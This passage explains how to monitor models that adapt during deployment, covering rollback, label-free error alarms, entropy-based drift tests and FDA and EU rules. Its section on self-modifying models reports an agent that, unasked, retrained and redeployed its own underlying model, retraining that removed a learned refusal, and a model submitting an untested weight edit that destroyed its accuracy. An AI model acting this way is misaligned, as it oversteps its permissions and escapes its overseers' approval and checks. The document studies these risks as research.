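Rollback replaces the current weights with a saved copy, and the scheduled resets described earlier are a simple form of it. Rollback can't undo diagnoses that a hospital has acted on, and someone has to decide when to roll back and to which copy. If errors built up slowly, yesterday's copy may already be bad. The safest choice is the most recent copy that passed a test on labeled data.

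The simplest such test uses a fixed set of labeled source examples. An operator might run the current model on the same 1,000 images every hour, without letting it learn from them. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% would be too large to be sampling error, which is about 1 point. This test reliably detects collapse and forgetting of the source domain, but it can't measure accuracy on the target. In Zhao and colleagues' example of perfect alignment, a model that was wrong about every target input would get a perfect score. A road model can also fail a test on clear images because it has become worse in clear weather, even if it is doing well in the fog it is driving through. If the hospital or car maker can get a few recent target labels, it can check accuracy on the target directly.

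### Raising an alarm without target labels

A model's confidence is available for every input, but it can be a misleading warning signal. Tent trains the model to be confident, so confidence can rise while accuracy falls. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, ran several methods of this kind on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the gap between confidence and accuracy tended to grow.

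Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm that uses confidence more carefully. It flags an input as uncertain if the model's confidence falls below a cutoff. Let F be the share of target inputs that it flags, C the share that it flags although the model is right, and M the share that it doesn't flag although the model is wrong. The target error is then exactly

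E = F − C + M.

Without target labels, the operator can measure only F. The monitor therefore replaces C with C_S, the share of labeled source inputs that it flags although the model is right, and leaves out M:

E ≥ F − C_S, provided that C ≤ C_S + M.

If the monitor flags 30% of target inputs and C_S is 8%, the error is at least 22%. The monitor averages this lower bound over all batches so far, subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and raises an alarm when the result exceeds the source error by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

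The monitor has to update its cutoff as the model changes, because a fixed cutoff would flag fewer and fewer inputs as Tent made the model more confident. At every step, the monitor picks the cutoff that best separates the current model's correct answers from its mistakes on 1,000 labeled source examples.

If the condition on C holds and the inputs are independent, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 20% with the paper's settings, however long the stream. The condition can fail if fog lowers the model's confidence on inputs it still gets right. Suppose 25% of target inputs are flagged but correct and 2% are unflagged but wrong. The true error is then 7%, and the estimate of 22% would trigger a needless alarm. Nobody can check the condition without target labels. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for a car's camera, because consecutive frames are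 far from independent.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on a stream of ImageNet-C images with gradually increasing noise. Tent kept the error below the limit for longer, which supports the case for adapting, but the error eventually passed it. The monitor detected this not much later than a version with access to the target labels. An alarm that treated the model's lack of confidence as its error rate missed the failure in all but one case. Across four adaptation methods, the monitor raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet images and raised one within 25 steps under severe noise. The condition on C held for the adapting models, apart from small violations early in some streams.

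It also detected a collapse induced on purpose by setting Tent's step size so large that the model gave every image the same label. Recalibration probably explains the detection. A collapsed model is also wrong about nearly all the labeled source examples, so the best cutoff flags almost everything. A model that stays accurate on the source while making confident mistakes on the target would be much harder to detect, and the guarantee doesn't cover missed failures because it limits only false alarms.

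The monitor can also be slow to raise an alarm, because it tracks the average error since the start. Suppose a car's model has an error of 10% for 10,000 batches, or nearly six hours of driving, and then the error jumps to 90%. Even if every label were available, the average wouldn't pass 15% for another 667 batches, or about 24 minutes. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays they observed may be too long for uses where a late alarm does more harm than a false one. Restarting the average more often would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

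The choice of signal also depends on the adaptation method. For methods that change only the last layer, such as T3A, confidence varied too little between images at first, and the alarm failed under severe shifts. The distance from an image's features to the nearest class prototype worked better.

### Betting on a change in entropy

Bar and colleagues' monitor doesn't estimate error at all. It tests whether the model's prediction entropies still follow the pattern they had on the source data:

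1. Before deployment, record the model's entropies on unlabeled source inputs.
2. For each new input, compute u, the share of the source entropies that lie below the new one.
3. Start with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiply it by 1 + ε(u − ½) after each input. The monitor sets ε, a number between −2 and 2, using earlier inputs only.

If nothing has changed, u averages one half and every bet is fair, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If fog raises u to about 0.8 and ε is 1, the stake grows by a factor of 1.3 per image and passes 20 after 12 images.

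This test reacts quickly and needs no labels, but it detects changes in entropy rather than losses of accuracy. Bar and colleagues note that a change in class proportions could trigger it, for example if a clinic starts seeing more patients with a disease that is hard to diagnose. The test would miss a shift that makes the model wrong without changing its entropies.

The researchers also use the bets to guide adaptation. Their method, POEM, adjusts the normalization parameters to bring the entropies back to the source pattern, whereas Tent would keep lowering them. On the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, processing one image at a time, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA. It left the model almost unchanged on unshifted images. Once POEM has restored the source pattern, the monitor stops raising alarms, even if the predictions are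 wrong, so an operator who uses both needs a separate check on accuracy.

### Models that retrain or edit themselves

Two studies from 2026 show what can happen when a language model makes larger changes to itself and decides when and how to make them. Neither is strictly label-free adaptation, since one agent chose its own training examples and the other model received graded answers.

In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent had the routine task of fixing an application that gave users incorrect answers. The same language model powered both the application and the agent. Nobody told the agent to train or replace the model, but it had access to the weights, the training tools and the means to deploy a new version. It identified the model as the problem, retrained it and deployed the new version, so future copies of the agent also ran on the retrained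 model. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task suggested it, although they completed the whole process less reliably. They proposed retraining less often when the application had an obvious fix elsewhere.

Irregular also showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it, and that retraining could remove a learned refusal. Both changes would affect every service that used the model. An agent allowed both to train models and to install software can change its own successor without anyone's approval, even if the organization has good reasons for granting each permission. Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether a task permits changes to the model, and evaluating any new model before deploying it.

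Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights and its graded answers to math problems. The model wrote code to change the weights directly, without gradients or training. In the most successful sessions, outside software tested each proposed edit once on practice problems the model could not see, and the model then decided whether to submit it. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, partly because fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion.

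Smaller models in the same family did badly. A 9-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights and submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, which cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. This happened in an earlier version of the experiment without the outside test, so the study doesn't show how much that test would have helped. Still, it would be safer to let the test block an edit whatever the model decides. The test would also have to cover refusals and private data, since math scores don't measure either.

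The study also shows that limiting the number of changed weights offers little protection. When Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 58.5% to zero.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get approval for future changes in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer's application to sell the device includes a plan, which should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. After authorization, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. According to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*,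 changes outside the plan still need FDA review.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar rule. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. The Act also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a kind of feedback loop that self-training creates.

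These high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules start to apply on August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

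Test-time adaptation doesn't fit easily under either set of rules. A manufacturer can specify in advance which parameters may change, the loss, the step size, the limits and the conditions for rollback, but not the resulting weights, which depend on data from future patients. Tent also puts each update into use without validating it. It is unclear whether regulators would accept a well-tested procedure in place of a test of each new version.

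No clear public evidence shows that any FDA-authorized device updates its weights continuously while in use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports about 1,450 authorized AI-enabled devices. MedDeviceGuide, an industry guide, describes most of them as "locked", meaning that the same input always produces the same output. By that definition, a network that recomputes its normalization statistics for every batch is not locked, even though its learned weights never change.

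A manufacturer could instead adapt a copy of the model on recent scans, test it on a labeled sample from the same hospital, and release it as a planned change. Every hospital would then have a known version. This would suit gradual shifts, such as those caused by an aging scanner, but would be too slow for sudden ones. After a sudden shift, the hospital would have to send doubtful cases to a doctor or stop using the model until the update arrived.
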